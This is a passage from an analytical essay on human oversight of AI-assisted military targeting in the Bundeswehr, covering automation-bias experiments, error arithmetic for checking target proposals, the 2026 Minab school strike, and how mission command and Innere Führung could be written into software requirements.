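Finally, she must be *free to say no without penalty*. Penalties include more than disciplinary charges. If rejecting a recommendation takes ten minutes of paperwork and approving it takes none, avoiding the paperwork will be one of her reasons to approve. If a superior ranks shifts by how many targets they confirm, improving her shift's rank will be another.

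### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation or overlook something because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

For some years the main evidence on military-style tasks was a study of 9,000 adults in nine countries by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. They ran it in 2022, before most people had used an AI chatbot, and published it in 2024. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or enemy and could change their answers after receiving advice. Those with a little knowledge of AI relied on it too much, while the most knowledgeable did better. Only 25 of the 9,000 got the study's questions about AI right. The participants were civilians, and Germany was not one of the nine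 countries.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. Each cadet practised on five aircraft with feedback, then classified ten more by the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, the cadets received a recommendation from a "team member", described as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They could then confirm or change their answer. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with the 702 participants in the earlier study who had attended university and were no older than 25.

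On the easier aircraft, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. For trials in which it was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials, about as often as civilians (45.1 percent), and concludes that aversion is much more common than automation bias. The 44.4 percent is probably too high, because the paper seems to count nearly every trial with AI advice, even those in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed, where keeping the answer is not aversion. With 236 cadets, five easier aircraft each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there would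 be about 524 such trials, and the paper counts 516.

Trusting a machine too little is also a problem. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found too little trust more common than too much, though this varied with the context. Kahn and colleagues cite the case of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct information from the ship's combat system. An operator who rejected every recommendation would never show automation bias but would be useless. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore argues that a test must count both the errors people catch and the correct output they leave unchanged.

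The West Point figures may well make the cadets look better than they would in practice. The cadets had to commit themselves before they saw the advice, which *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists as a way to reduce over-reliance. A targeting screen normally shows the proposal first. The adviser in the experiment was also wrong about half the time, which keeps people alert. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more errors of over-reliance when the automation was consistently accurate, so a good system may be harder to check than a mediocre one.

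The labels also affected how often cadets changed their answers. They did so in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, and in 4.6 percent when it had not. The "tested" adviser was just as likely to be wrong, so the cadets were trusting what they had been told about the system, as soldiers usually must. Kahn and colleagues take the difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be if the label were true.

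Adding explanations doesn't reliably help. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Developers of targeting software that explains its proposals have to take this effect into account.

These findings provide little direct evidence about German troops. The cadets were American, about 23 years old and training to become officers, and fewer than half of those invited took part. Bundeswehr operators will include sergeants in their forties and reservists who last saw a targeting screen two years ago. Kahn and colleagues call for studies of non-commissioned and older officers for similar reasons. No comparable experiment with German soldiers seems to have appeared.

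Military education may protect against automation bias, and if so Innere Führung might too, but the data don't establish this. The cadets were better at the task from the start. They got 77 percent right in practice, while the civilians got 52 percent, which is close to guessing. The cadets also knew more about AI, and the academy had selected them. Kahn and colleagues adjust for practice scores and AI knowledge but say that they cannot prove training made the difference. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed older research in 2010 and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. The Bundeswehr could find out more by giving extra training to a randomly chosen half of the students in a course and then testing everyone.

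Participants in the West Point study also faced no superior, enemy or deaths. The design could not show what they would have overlooked if the adviser had given no advice. A headquarters that works from a machine's list of forty buildings risks such oversights every day.

### How many wrong targets pass

Suppose that 5 percent of the targets a system proposes are wrong. A proper check takes an officer three minutes and finds nine out of ten wrong targets. When proposals arrive faster than she can check them, she checks as many as she can and approves the rest unchecked, which takes hardly any time.

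| Proposals per hour | Officers | Share checked | Wrong proposals per hour | Wrong targets approved per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | all | 1 | 0.1 |
| 60 | 1 | one third | 3 | 2.1 |
| 120 | 1 | one sixth | 6 | 5.1 |
| 120 | 6 | all | 6 | 0.6 |

The last column is *n* × *e* × (1 − *c* × *d*), where *n* is the number of proposals, *e* the error rate, *c* the share checked and *d* the share of errors that a check finds. When a single officer receives six times as many proposals, about fifty times as many wrong targets get through, although the software's error rate is the same. If she instead spends thirty seconds on each of the 120 proposals and finds half the errors, three wrong targets an hour still get through.

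The error rate is hard to determine. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, on the Maven Smart System, American targeting software built by Palantir. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent of the time in bad conditions. Human analysts were correct 84 percent of the time. These figures are old, and identifying an object is only one step towards proposing a target. But if 40 percent of proposals were wrong instead of 5 percent, the single officer facing 120 proposals would approve about 41 wrong targets an hour.

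Real campaigns are fast enough for such calculations to matter. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces, with Maven's help, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their 2026 war on Iran. That is one every 86 seconds, but the figure doesn't show how long each check took, because many officers shared the work and planners had probably prepared many of the targets beforehand. Even so, if only 1 percent of 1,000 daily proposals are wrong and checks catch nine in ten of those errors, one wrong target gets through each day. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets over 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

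The solution in the table's last row requires six officers, but armies buy such software partly to save staff. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using Maven needed only twenty people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the Iraq war. Some of those two thousand presumably did clerical work that is no longer needed, but others may have noticed mistakes.

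Adding officers helps only with errors they can detect. If two of the six wrong proposals come from outdated records and the officers check them against the same records, they will approve both however long they look. The six officers then approve 2.4 wrong targets an hour instead of 0.6.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations mission put the death toll at 157 and saw grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Egypt Independent reports that Iranian state media gave the toll as 168 children and 14 adults.

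President Trump first blamed Iran, without giving evidence. The next day the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of an American-type Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, ProPublica reports. The Pentagon's preliminary findings then pointed to the United States. In a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), people familiar with the matter attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. Investigators sent their findings to the responsible American command in April. An official told reporters that the failures went back years and involved several layers. By late November the Pentagon had not published the results.

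The most widely reported cause of the Minab school strike is that the military mistook the site for a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, explains that the site had changed, but nobody had adequately updated the intelligence record. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* adds that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Reviewers who had only the old information and did not compare images would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

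Sources disagree about how much AI contributed. EconoTimes relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that the military missed a note identifying the building as a school. The Arms Control Association reports that critics blame over-reliance on AI for this and other errors in the campaign, but Semafor's sources blame people.

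Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault in the strike, Outlook India reported in September 2026 in "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery". Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a human made the final decision.

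They may all be right, but that would settle little. A human who made the final decision with only an old record could have spent half an hour on it and still approved the strike. That would be a failure of information. It would be automation bias only if the reviewers had the means to check and didn't use them because they trusted the system. The public evidence doesn't show which it was, how long the reviewers had, or whether anyone who hesitated could have delayed the strike. The reviewers seem to have lacked independent information, at least in any form they used, and under the conditions set out above, that alone makes their approval a poor example of human judgment.

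The case doesn't show that less software would have saved the school. The Decoder reports that people kept the outdated record, and that some targeting experts hope an automatic comparison with public maps will flag such sites for a human to examine. This could help if somebody has time to examine them. So far there is little sign of a general benefit to civilians. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation of early American military AI in Somalia, found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that armies deploy these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

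### Plausibility checks and practice without AI

The German defence ministry's 2026 AI concept requires staff to be competent to check whether an AI's proposals are plausible, so that they can identify faulty ones and act accordingly. In critical areas, staff must also keep practising without AI.

A plausibility check can show only that a proposal could be right, not that it is. Anyone with the old record would have found it entirely plausible that the site in Minab was a naval base. The BMVg requires results to be comprehensible to users and, where necessary, verifiable in detail, which comes closer to what an operator needs. But it doesn't require the check to use a source other than the system's own data.

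The ministry does best on understanding errors. Anyone who regularly uses AI results in decisions must take a course that covers the technology's limits, biased systems and humanitarian law, though its minimum contents do not mention automation bias. Operators of specialised systems must be able to evaluate the results critically, and each weapons project has to plan its own training. The ministry also requires error rates to be measured once a system is in service, but it doesn't expressly require anyone to show them to the operator. For everyone else with access to the Bundeswehr's computers, there is a basic course that planners should keep short and undemanding.

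The ministry's concept sets neither a minimum time for each check nor a maximum number of proposals per officer, so it doesn't help an officer who receives 120 proposals an hour. The ministry expects AI to make combat faster, and it wants its rules to enable responsible use of AI without substantially restricting or delaying that use.

The ministry offers some support for saying no, but mainly to leaders. Their training should enable them to permit AI, limit it, answer for doing so, and hold their ground in a conflict over whether to use it. The operator below them gets no equivalent support. Much depends on whether her standing order leaves the result of the check open and whether her superior takes Innere Führung seriously. The ministry also reminds planners that people are sometimes slower and more prone to error than AI systems. That is often true, but it doesn't make it easier for a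 sergeant to justify rejecting nine recommendations in a row.

The second part of the answer is about loss of skill. The BMVg warns that staff who use AI constantly or wrongly can lose abilities they need when it fails. It wants regular practice without AI, alternative procedures for partial or complete failures, and training in those procedures. The stated purpose is to withstand disruption, for instance by an enemy. Such practice also helps judgment when the AI is working, because someone who has never found a launcher in a drone picture unaided has nothing of her own to compare with the red box on the screen. The ministry does not specify which areas are critical or how often people must practise, so a commander short of exercise time could schedule very little practice and still comply.

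The ministry's concept already contains a better rule, in a passage on language models for staff and administrative work. It requires that the steps of a person's own judgment always remain visible, so that people don't lose competence. At a targeting screen, this could mean that the officer records what she sees in the video before the software shows its label, as the West Point cadets did with their aircraft. This step would take time, and commanders in a hurry would want to switch it off.

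Practice without AI also doesn't teach a crew to spot one wrong proposal among twenty right ones. To train that skill, instructors would have to hide known false targets in an exercise and count how many the crew approves, as well as how many genuine targets it rejects. The ministry already requires representative tests before it clears an AI system for use, but those requirements concern the software, so a system could meet them all without anyone having measured how many false targets a tired crew approves.

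## Mission command and centralized control

An officer who rejects a proposed target may have to explain her decision to a superior who has the same proposal on his own screen. Armed forces have long faced the question of how closely a superior should direct a subordinate. The German answer is mission command (*Führen mit Auftrag* or *Auftragstaktik*), and Innere Führung depends on it more than on any other working method.

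### How mission command works

Suppose a brigade commander wants a battalion to keep the enemy from crossing a river before nightfall so that the rest of the brigade can withdraw. This is the *aim* and its purpose. He lends it engineers and an extra artillery battery as the *means*. The *limits* are that the battalion must stay on its own bank and must not fire into a village on the far side, where civilians are sheltering. The battalion commander has *freedom of execution* to decide the rest, such as where to put her companies and when to open fire.

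She also has a *duty to act when the situation changes*. At three o'clock her scouts find the enemy assembling boats twelve kilometres downstream, outside her sector, and the radio link to the brigade is dead. Nobody told her to guard that stretch, but a crossing there would also cut off the withdrawal. She should send a company and report it as soon as she can. If she stays put because her order did not mention boats, she has failed even though she disobeyed no order. The Bundeswehr handbook by the Centre for Innere Führung justifies this freedom partly by saying that soldiers themselves know best how to carry out a mission.

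Decentralization alone only moves decisions down the chain of command. A brigade could let every company approve its own artillery strikes, provided the software rates the target above 90 percent and the nearest house is at least 500 metres away. The company commander would then decide locally, but only by working through a checklist. A brigade could also tell its battalions to do whatever they think best, but without a common aim they might work against one another.

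Mission command is also compatible with keeping some decisions central. Germany's first military strategy, for example, was signed by General Breuer in April 2026. In the public version, BMVg's *Gesamtkonzeption militärische Verteidigung* (2026), the ministry wants the Bundeswehr to be able to command long-range precision strikes nationally, at a level well above a brigade. The battalion commander at the river does not need such missiles for her task, so controlling them centrally does not hinder her, but she would be badly hindered if the same headquarters decided when her mortars fired.

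### Why Innere Führung needs it

When superiors tell a soldier exactly which vehicle to hit, with which weapon and at which minute, she can still refuse a criminal order but is responsible for little else. The argument from responsibility requires soldiers to act on their own judgment, and mission command gives them decisions to make. The Centre's staff write in the Bundeswehr handbook that soldiers serve in freedom and should never think of themselves as small cogs. In the same book, Breuer calls for a return to mission command, which suggests that he thought it had weakened well before targeting software arrived.

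Mission command can exist without Innere Führung. Prussian and German armies practised it long before the Basic Law, and Wehrmacht officers used it skilfully in a criminal war. It gives soldiers freedom to act, but how they use that freedom depends on law and conscience, which the founders of the Bundeswehr had to add.

How firmly the Bundeswehr will hold on to mission command depends on its reasons for keeping it. Bock and Schmarsow, a rear admiral and a major writing about the role of AI in military command, insist on keeping it because no other concept fits multi-domain operations so well, meaning operations that combine forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in networks. This is a good military reason as long as it is true, but an army with no other reason would have to drop mission command once it could win more battles with central software. Innere Führung supplies a reason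 to keep mission command even if it is somewhat slower.

### The systems Germany is building

A battle management system is software that shows commanders where their own troops and the enemy are and transmits orders and reports. According to the Munich study *Künstliche Intelligenz in Streitkräften* (Metis, 2024), such systems already spare German soldiers from keeping a map by hand. They track friendly units continuously, and a soldier can report an enemy at the push of a button.

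Bock and Schmarsow were more critical in 2023. They wrote that command posts had useful programs, including one that marks good firing positions from terrain data and the expected direction of attack, but that these programs could not exchange data. Soldiers had to turn from one screen to another and transfer the results themselves, a method they call the "swivel-chair interface". The Bundeswehr has since set up a centre for the digitalisation of its land forces in Munster. In November 2026, hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr will ukrainisches Führungssystem DELTA testen* reported that Germany wants to develop Ukraine's battle management system, DELTA, together with the Ukrainians and test it in the Bundeswehr. Testing DELTA does not mean adopting it, but the plan suggests that Germany has not fully settled which battle management system its brigades will use.

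Uranos KI is a reconnaissance project, so it belongs at the start of the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. In *Souveränität heißt nicht Autarkie*, Locker and Brink (2026) asked Lieutenant General Michael Vetter, who heads the defence ministry's department for innovation and cyber, how much AI a kill chain can take and what Uranos can actually do. They were still asking this in September 2026, which suggests that the project has not yet been proven in service. The effect of any such project on mission command depends mainly on who receives its results. A battalion that gets them directly can act on them, but if they go to a higher headquarters first, the battalion receives them as orders.

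The "combat cloud" is the most ambitious of these plans. According to SpaceWatch.Global's *Space Café Radio* (March 2026), Major General Fleischmann of the Bundeswehr's cyber service describes the goal as connecting all available sensors on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in networks, with AI processing the data. The idea is several years old. The BMVg listed a "Multi Domain Combat Cloud" among its activities in a digital report that also reviewed 2022. In the 2026 strategy, Germany still intends to create and expand the "Digital Backbone", a continuous cloud-based platform with robust communications, in a build-up that runs to 2039.

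Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who commands the cyber service, spoke in September 2026 about the combat cloud and a "kill web". Stache (2026), in *Cyber-Inspekteur zu Combat Cloud, Kill Web und Bundeswehr-Satelliten*, quotes him as calling the transparency of the battlefield an essential lesson of the war in Ukraine. In a kill web, as officers generally use the term, any sensor can pass a target to any suitable weapon, whichever unit owns it. For example, a battalion's drone might find a launcher that the brigade's guns then destroy. This is quick, but the battalion commander may not learn of an attack in her own sector until it has started.

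### Superiors who can see the details

The first effect on mission command comes from the shared live picture. A brigade commander who once waited for a report can now watch a company halt in front of a wood, and may well want to tell it to go round the left side.

German documents disagree about how much a brigade commander will see. In the strategy, the BMVg describes a "transparent battlefield" on which it is already hard to escape real-time reconnaissance. The Centre's staff predicted in 2023 that the battlefield would not be transparent, however many sensors there were, and that confusion and uncertainty would grow. The two views can be reconciled, because sensors reveal some things much better than others. Vehicles have become hard to hide, and a screen shows them well, but it doesn't show that a company has not slept for two nights or that a farmer has just warned the soldiers about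 mines on the left side of the wood. The commander therefore sees enough to interfere, but often lacks the information to do it well.

Forecasts make it more tempting for commanders to interfere in their subordinates' decisions. Bock and Schmarsow describe how a commander today notices that something in an operation has to change and issues a new order, which takes effect after a while. They want software to predict the need in advance, for instance from unexpectedly heavy fighting that will affect losses, supplies or morale, so that the commander can act before the problem arises. He is supposed to assess the forecast for himself. Acting early could save lives. But a battalion commander who would have dealt with a shortage herself at five o'clock may now get instructions about it at three, and after a few weeks she will probably start waiting for them.

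The future battle management system that Bock and Schmarsow propose would show each user the information that suits his or her role and level. A brigade commander might see companies but no individual vehicles unless he asked for them. AI would select and prioritise the channels. The proposal is mainly meant to help staffs work efficiently, but the same filter could protect subordinates' freedom of execution if it were used deliberately for that purpose. Commanders would have to accept seeing less than the technology could show them, and in a crisis they would be strongly tempted to switch the filter off.

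An exercise could measure how often superiors would meddle. The Bundeswehr could give half of its brigade staffs the full picture and the other half a filtered one, then count the instructions that told subordinates how to achieve the aim and compare how well each half performed.

### Software that chooses for both levels

The second effect gives neither the superior nor the subordinate more control. Bock and Schmarsow expect AI to rank targets and propose a mix of weapons against them, from jamming to shells, within the law and the rule of proportionality. Officers used to make these choices, with the brigade assigning guns to battalions and each battalion deciding how to use them.

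A simple version of such software multiplies a target's value by the chance of destroying it. Suppose the battalion at the river has ammunition for one salvo and two possible targets:

| Target | Value in the software | Chance of destruction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket launcher | 10 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Bridging vehicle | 7 | 0.8 | 5.6 |

The software recommends the launcher. For a commander whose task is to stop a crossing, the bridging vehicle matters more than anything else on the far bank. If she could raise its value to 10, its score would be 8.0 and the recommendation would change. Her freedom of execution therefore depends on who may set the values. If the brigade fixes them for everyone, it has in effect given all its battalions a detailed order. If the values are manufacturer's defaults that nobody has reviewed since delivery, neither commander has chosen the target, although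 both will appear in the record.

Time pressure can also remove the choice. Bock and Schmarsow imagine that a shell's flight time might one day be the only delay between the report of an enemy and the impact. They add that a human must still decide, or be able to. Both cannot be true of the same shot, because a delay of only the flight time leaves no time for a human decision after the report. Somebody must have made that decision beforehand by approving a class of targets.

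Operational planning could change in a similar way. When a German headquarters receives a new mission, it first works out what the mission requires of it. Mission command depends on this step, because it is where the subordinate connects her part with her superior's purpose. Metis expects AI to write up the superior's decision as an order and help the units below break it down, since both tasks follow fixed patterns. A battalion commander could then receive a finished plan in her name. It might be better than her own because, as Metis points out, software can compare options against the given constraints more systematically than a commander who follows personal preferences, perhaps without noticing. If the tool lays out three plans and their drawbacks, she still makes the decision, but if it delivers a single plan at the last minute, the decision is hers only formally.

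Metis illustrates the difference with two images adapted from Paul Scharre and from Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke. In the *centaur*, a human head on a horse's body, the human understands, judges and answers for what happens, while the machine collects data and supplies speed and strength. In the *minotaur*, a bull's head on a human body, the machine sets the priorities, and the human carries them out and takes responsibility without real control. Metis' example is a battle management system that generates targets and presents them under time pressure until the human, through automation bias, approves one every few seconds or minutes without knowing why. Metis compares this with automated warehouses, where an algorithm determines what people fetch and pack. The worst case would be machine-generated orders that send the army's own soldiers into danger.

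These images fit one human and one machine, but an army has many humans at different levels. A brigade commander may set the values, adjust the software's priorities and overrule it, so the brigade looks like a centaur to him. His battalions, which receive a stream of targets with weapons already assigned, experience the same system as a minotaur. An inspector who visited only the brigade headquarters would see human control and miss its absence in the battalions.

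### More freedom for junior leaders

The third effect works in the opposite direction, making soldiers with their own sensors and software less dependent on their superiors. Metis expects that AI will let troops get terrain data or reconnaissance from other sources, so they will no longer have to ask the next headquarters. A lieutenant with a cheap drone can look behind a hill herself instead of waiting two hours for another unit's aircraft. The BMVg writes in the strategy that armies can now produce simple systems quickly and cheaply, and it wants innovations from the troops to spread upwards.

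Some of this freedom is less than it seems. As an example of what soldiers might ask such a system, Metis gives a question about tomorrow's weather and where to attack from with the best cover. The weather is a question of fact, but choosing where to attack from is the sort of decision a lieutenant is there to make. If she always follows the network's answer, it in effect directs her in place of a superior, although nobody has given it command.

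When communications fail, junior leaders gain freedom of action whether or not anyone intends it. In a magazine issue on its cyber service, the Bundeswehr writes that without this service the troops could neither communicate securely nor operate together. An enemy who knows this will attack the networks first. Units then have to keep pursuing the last aim they received, as mission command has always assumed they can. The ministry sensibly wants redundant communications, but these will make such failures rarer without eliminating them.

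Lieutenants need practice in making their own decisions before they lose contact with their superiors. A lieutenant whose superiors directed every move during six months of exercises will have the authority to decide when the link fails, but no experience of doing so. The ministry's 2026 AI concept already requires practice without AI in critical areas. For mission command, the Bundeswehr would also have to practise without direction from superiors, by cutting the connection to the brigade while local tools keep working.

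### Old concepts and new software

Which of these effects prevails depends partly on how the Bundeswehr organises itself around the technology. In *Kriegstüchtig(er) durch KI?*, a study from the German Institute for Defence and Strategic Studies in Hamburg, Werner (2026) argues that the Bundeswehr has so far treated AI as an addition to traditional weapons and operational concepts, and so has not made full use of its potential. He relies on Andrew Krepinevich's account, in which a revolution in military affairs occurs only when technological change is combined with new military systems, new operational concepts and a changed organisation.

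Werner illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Manuel DeLanda. A nomad, a horse and a bow together can do what none of them can do alone, and many such riders can form a cavalry unit that seizes the initiative on a battlefield. The unit can in turn enable or restrict its members. Without good coordination, neither the rider nor the army benefits.

An army could follow this advice in opposite ways. It could build its new concepts around a central cloud that assigns targets to whichever unit is best placed, or around small units that have their own drones and software and share what they find. Either would do more than add to old methods. Innere Führung and the vulnerability of networks are both reasons to prefer the small units. Scarcity is a reason to prefer the central cloud, since an army with few long-range missiles can't let every battalion decide how to use them.

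The BMVg observes in its strategy that automation speeds up operations and reduces human influence. It later concludes that humans remain central but that the Bundeswehr must become faster through the responsible use of automation. The strategy doesn't explain how people can stay central to a process that reduces their influence. Its public version appears to mention neither mission command nor Innere Führung, although the secret one may. This omission is surprising in a document meant to guide the troops for years, especially as the general who signed it had asked for a return to mission command less than three years earlier.

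### Giving a machine a mission

Using autonomous weapons resembles mission command in some ways. The commander who sent loitering munitions over a road for six hours gave them something like an aim (destroy military vehicles), set limits of area, time and type of target, and left the execution to them. Like a superior with a distant subordinate, he did not expect to watch every step.

The comparison holds for the form of the instruction but not for the understanding of its purpose. A lieutenant sent to the same road would have known what the order was for. When refugees arrived in old army lorries that fitted the description, she would have held her fire, because killing them would do nothing to stop an enemy advance. Under mission command, a superior can set few limits because he relies on the subordinate to use this understanding when something unforeseen happens. A munition that recognises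 only vehicle types cannot do this, so its settings have to cover every situation in advance. The commander must therefore give it narrower limits than he would give a lieutenant, which makes his instruction more like a detailed fire plan than a mission.

Better software may narrow this difference. Metis argued in 2024 that machines do not decide in the proper sense, because they cannot imagine futures of their own accord or reflect on a decision and give reasons for it. But it allowed that their technical limits might be temporary. A future weapon might well infer that the lorries are not what its commander had in mind. That would make it much safer, and an army might reasonably give it wider limits.

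Mission command divides responsibility between two people, one for the aim and the other for the execution. A lieutenant who departs from an order answers for doing so, and the brigade commander can ask for her reasons and trust her more or less next time. A machine given a mission would not be a subordinate in this sense, because the commander could not share responsibility with it. The more freedom he granted it, the more he would have to answer for actions he had not judged.

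### A strike that the battalion rejects

At ten past two, the battle management system marks a vehicle beside a farm across the river. It rates the vehicle as an enemy command post with 92 percent confidence and recommends a salvo from the extra battery. The battalion commander rejects the recommendation. Two of her scouts are lying 300 metres from the farm, and firing now would give away the position of guns that she needs for the crossing she expects at four. The brigade commander's screen shows a valuable target, a high rating and the word "rejected", but not her reasons.

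If a commander does nothing when his subordinate holds her fire, he is practising mission command. He gave her the battery to stop a crossing, and deciding when to use it is part of carrying out that task. He may also ask why she is waiting, but the wording matters a great deal. "Why haven't you fired?" sounds like a reprimand, while she can answer "What are you saving the battery for?" in one sentence.

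He also has the authority to order the strike, and if he does, he takes over much of the responsibility. She must tell him about the scouts if he doesn't know. If he has the same information and only weighs it differently, he should leave the decision to her, since she knows more about what is happening at the river. But he may know something that she does not, for instance that this vehicle is directing rocket fire at the neighbouring battalion. The wider aim then outweighs her plan for the guns. Even so, he can tell her why the vehicle must be out of action by half past two and let her pull the scouts back first or use mortars instead.

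When a battalion commander rejects a strike, the worst response is to fire the brigade's own guns instead, and a kill web makes that the easiest response. The guns are in range, the software offers them as the next best weapon, and a staff officer accepts. Nobody has explicitly overruled the commander, but she has lost control of what happens in front of her troops, and her scouts may die in a strike she rejected to protect them. A simple rule would prevent this: when a commander rejects a strike in her own sector, the system must not offer it to another unit until somebody has spoken to her.

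Now suppose she was wrong. The vehicle drives off at twenty past two, and that evening its crew directs a successful crossing. An investigator who opens the log finds a correct recommendation that she rejected. The log mentions the scouts only if she had time to type a few words. Metis mentions as an advantage of AI that nobody on a staff has to fear a bad appraisal for content the software produced. This protects an officer who accepts a bad recommendation, because she can blame the system, but not one who rejects a good recommendation.

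Her superior can correct this by judging her on what she knew at ten past two and on the task he had given her. If he judges her by the log instead, the other battalion commanders will hear about it within a day and will approve the next strike the software recommends.

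## Writing the doctrine into technical requirements

When the battalion commander rejected the strike, her superior's screen showed one word and no reasons, because the software's specification had not called for a field to record them. Some German engineers and ethicists think a weapon's specification should include Innere Führung as a list of requirements that developers must meet and inspectors can test.

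*How AI Learns the Bundeswehr's "Innere Führung"* (Hofstetter and Verbovszky, 2023) sets out a detailed method for writing the doctrine into technical requirements. The paper, written for the Defense AI Observatory, a research group at the Bundeswehr's university in Hamburg, builds on Hofstetter's earlier German study, *Wie KI Innere Führung lernt* (2022). Yvonne Hofstetter co-runs the company 21strategies and leads the work on values in GhostPlay, a Bundeswehr-funded project that develops AI for fast military decisions, so she knows the method from practice and has a professional interest in its success.

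### From interviews to a specification

The method comes from IEEE 7000, a standard for dealing with ethical concerns while designing a system. The IEEE, a worldwide association of engineers, published it in September 2021, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted it a year later. Members of the IEEE's standards body disagreed about whether it should apply to defence systems, and the vote was very close.

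A team begins with a single system and its intended setting. Hofstetter and Verbovszky imagine a "Smart Gepard", a retired anti-aircraft tank in which AI replaces the crew of three. If the tank only demonstrates the technology, it mainly concerns auditors, parliament and the procurement agencies, but if it fights in Ukraine, it also affects soldiers, civilians and opposing governments. The team must also decide where the system ends, because a tank that takes its target data from a network depends on whoever supplies the data.

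Next, a *value lead*, who knows both ethics and the field, asks the people affected what good or harm the tank would do, which duties its users must never break, and how it would change their character, for instance by making them careless about killing at a distance. The value lead, who should keep personal opinions out of this, then groups the answers under core values such as human dignity. The people affected approve the groups before the team ranks them. The law influences the ranking, but so do the manufacturer's mission and economic interests, which fits badly with a doctrine that takes its standard from the constitution.

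Finally, the team writes *ethical value requirements*, which are technical or organisational rules precise enough to test. It asks what could defeat each requirement and adds safeguards.

Hofstetter and Verbovszky drew on interviews with ten officers in 2022 to find the Bundeswehr's values. The officers were not a representative sample. All ten supported the use of AI and held the military leader who uses it responsible for it, but the values they named ranged from a thirst for adventure to restraint. Hofstetter notes that answers in such studies often converge after ten to twelve interviews, and that these did not. She blames imprecise language and a lack of objective moral standards. A simpler explanation is that officers disagree about what the doctrine requires. One general expected other people to define "ethical" as their own side winning. The more the answers differ, the more the result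 depends on how the value lead sorts them. The interviews also included no civilians, whose views the method would require for a tank in combat.

### One value on its way to the screen

Hofstetter and Verbovszky follow human dignity from the doctrine to the Smart Gepard's controls. Suppose someone demands that the AI never act on its calculations without permission. The value lead records this as one way in which dignity shows itself, the human authorisation of fire. To authorise fire, the operator needs information, so the screen displays the probability that the target is a legitimate enemy ("98.9 percent"), a countdown of the seconds in which firing would still be useful, and a button that hands the engagement over to the AI. For the countdown, the chain looks like this:

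| Step | Smart Gepard |
|---|---|
| Core value | Human dignity |
| How it shows itself | A human authorises fire |
| Requirement | A countdown shows how long firing would still be useful |
| What could defeat it | The countdown is wrong in unfamiliar situations |
| Safeguard | Developers test it on data they did not use to build it |

Each step is sensible, and the last is specific enough for an engineer to build, but by then much of the original concern for dignity has been lost. An inspector could confirm that the countdown is accurate to a tenth of a second and still not know whether any operator had judged a target. The example includes no video and no second source. The countdown hurries the operator by showing how long she has left to fire, and nothing warns her if it is still too early to be sure. Even if the probability is accurate, about 11 in every 1,000 targets with that rating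 are wrong, and she can't tell from the number whether this is one of them.

This method measures whether the display works, although Hofstetter and Verbovszky say it makes the ethics of an AI measurable. They treat a threat to dignity itself as more serious than a wrong countdown and want the value lead to respond to such a threat with a wider assessment of the technology, but they don't say what result would stop the project.

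The officers also counted protecting the tank's own crew as part of dignity, and the surest way to protect a crew is to take it out of the tank. Dignity can therefore justify both removing people and keeping a person in the loop, so how the core values are ranked matters more than which ones are listed.

The method allows better requirements than the countdown. A contract could make purchase conditional on an exercise in which operators reject at least nine out of ten hidden false targets and accept at least nine out of ten genuine ones, with proposals arriving at the rate expected in combat. A manufacturer would fail if its display made operators too ready to accept the system's proposals.

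The officers also suggested another requirement. One said that a military leader should decide whether to use the AI, without anyone telling him he must. Hofstetter and Verbovszky report this freedom as a condition on which officers would accept responsibility, but they don't turn it into a requirement. An organisational rule would have to forbid commanders from ordering a unit to use the system and ensure that the unit can do its job without it. Such a rule would be closer to Innere Führung than anything on the Smart Gepard's screen, though the army would have to pay to train crews to work both with and without the system.

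### Assisting perception and will

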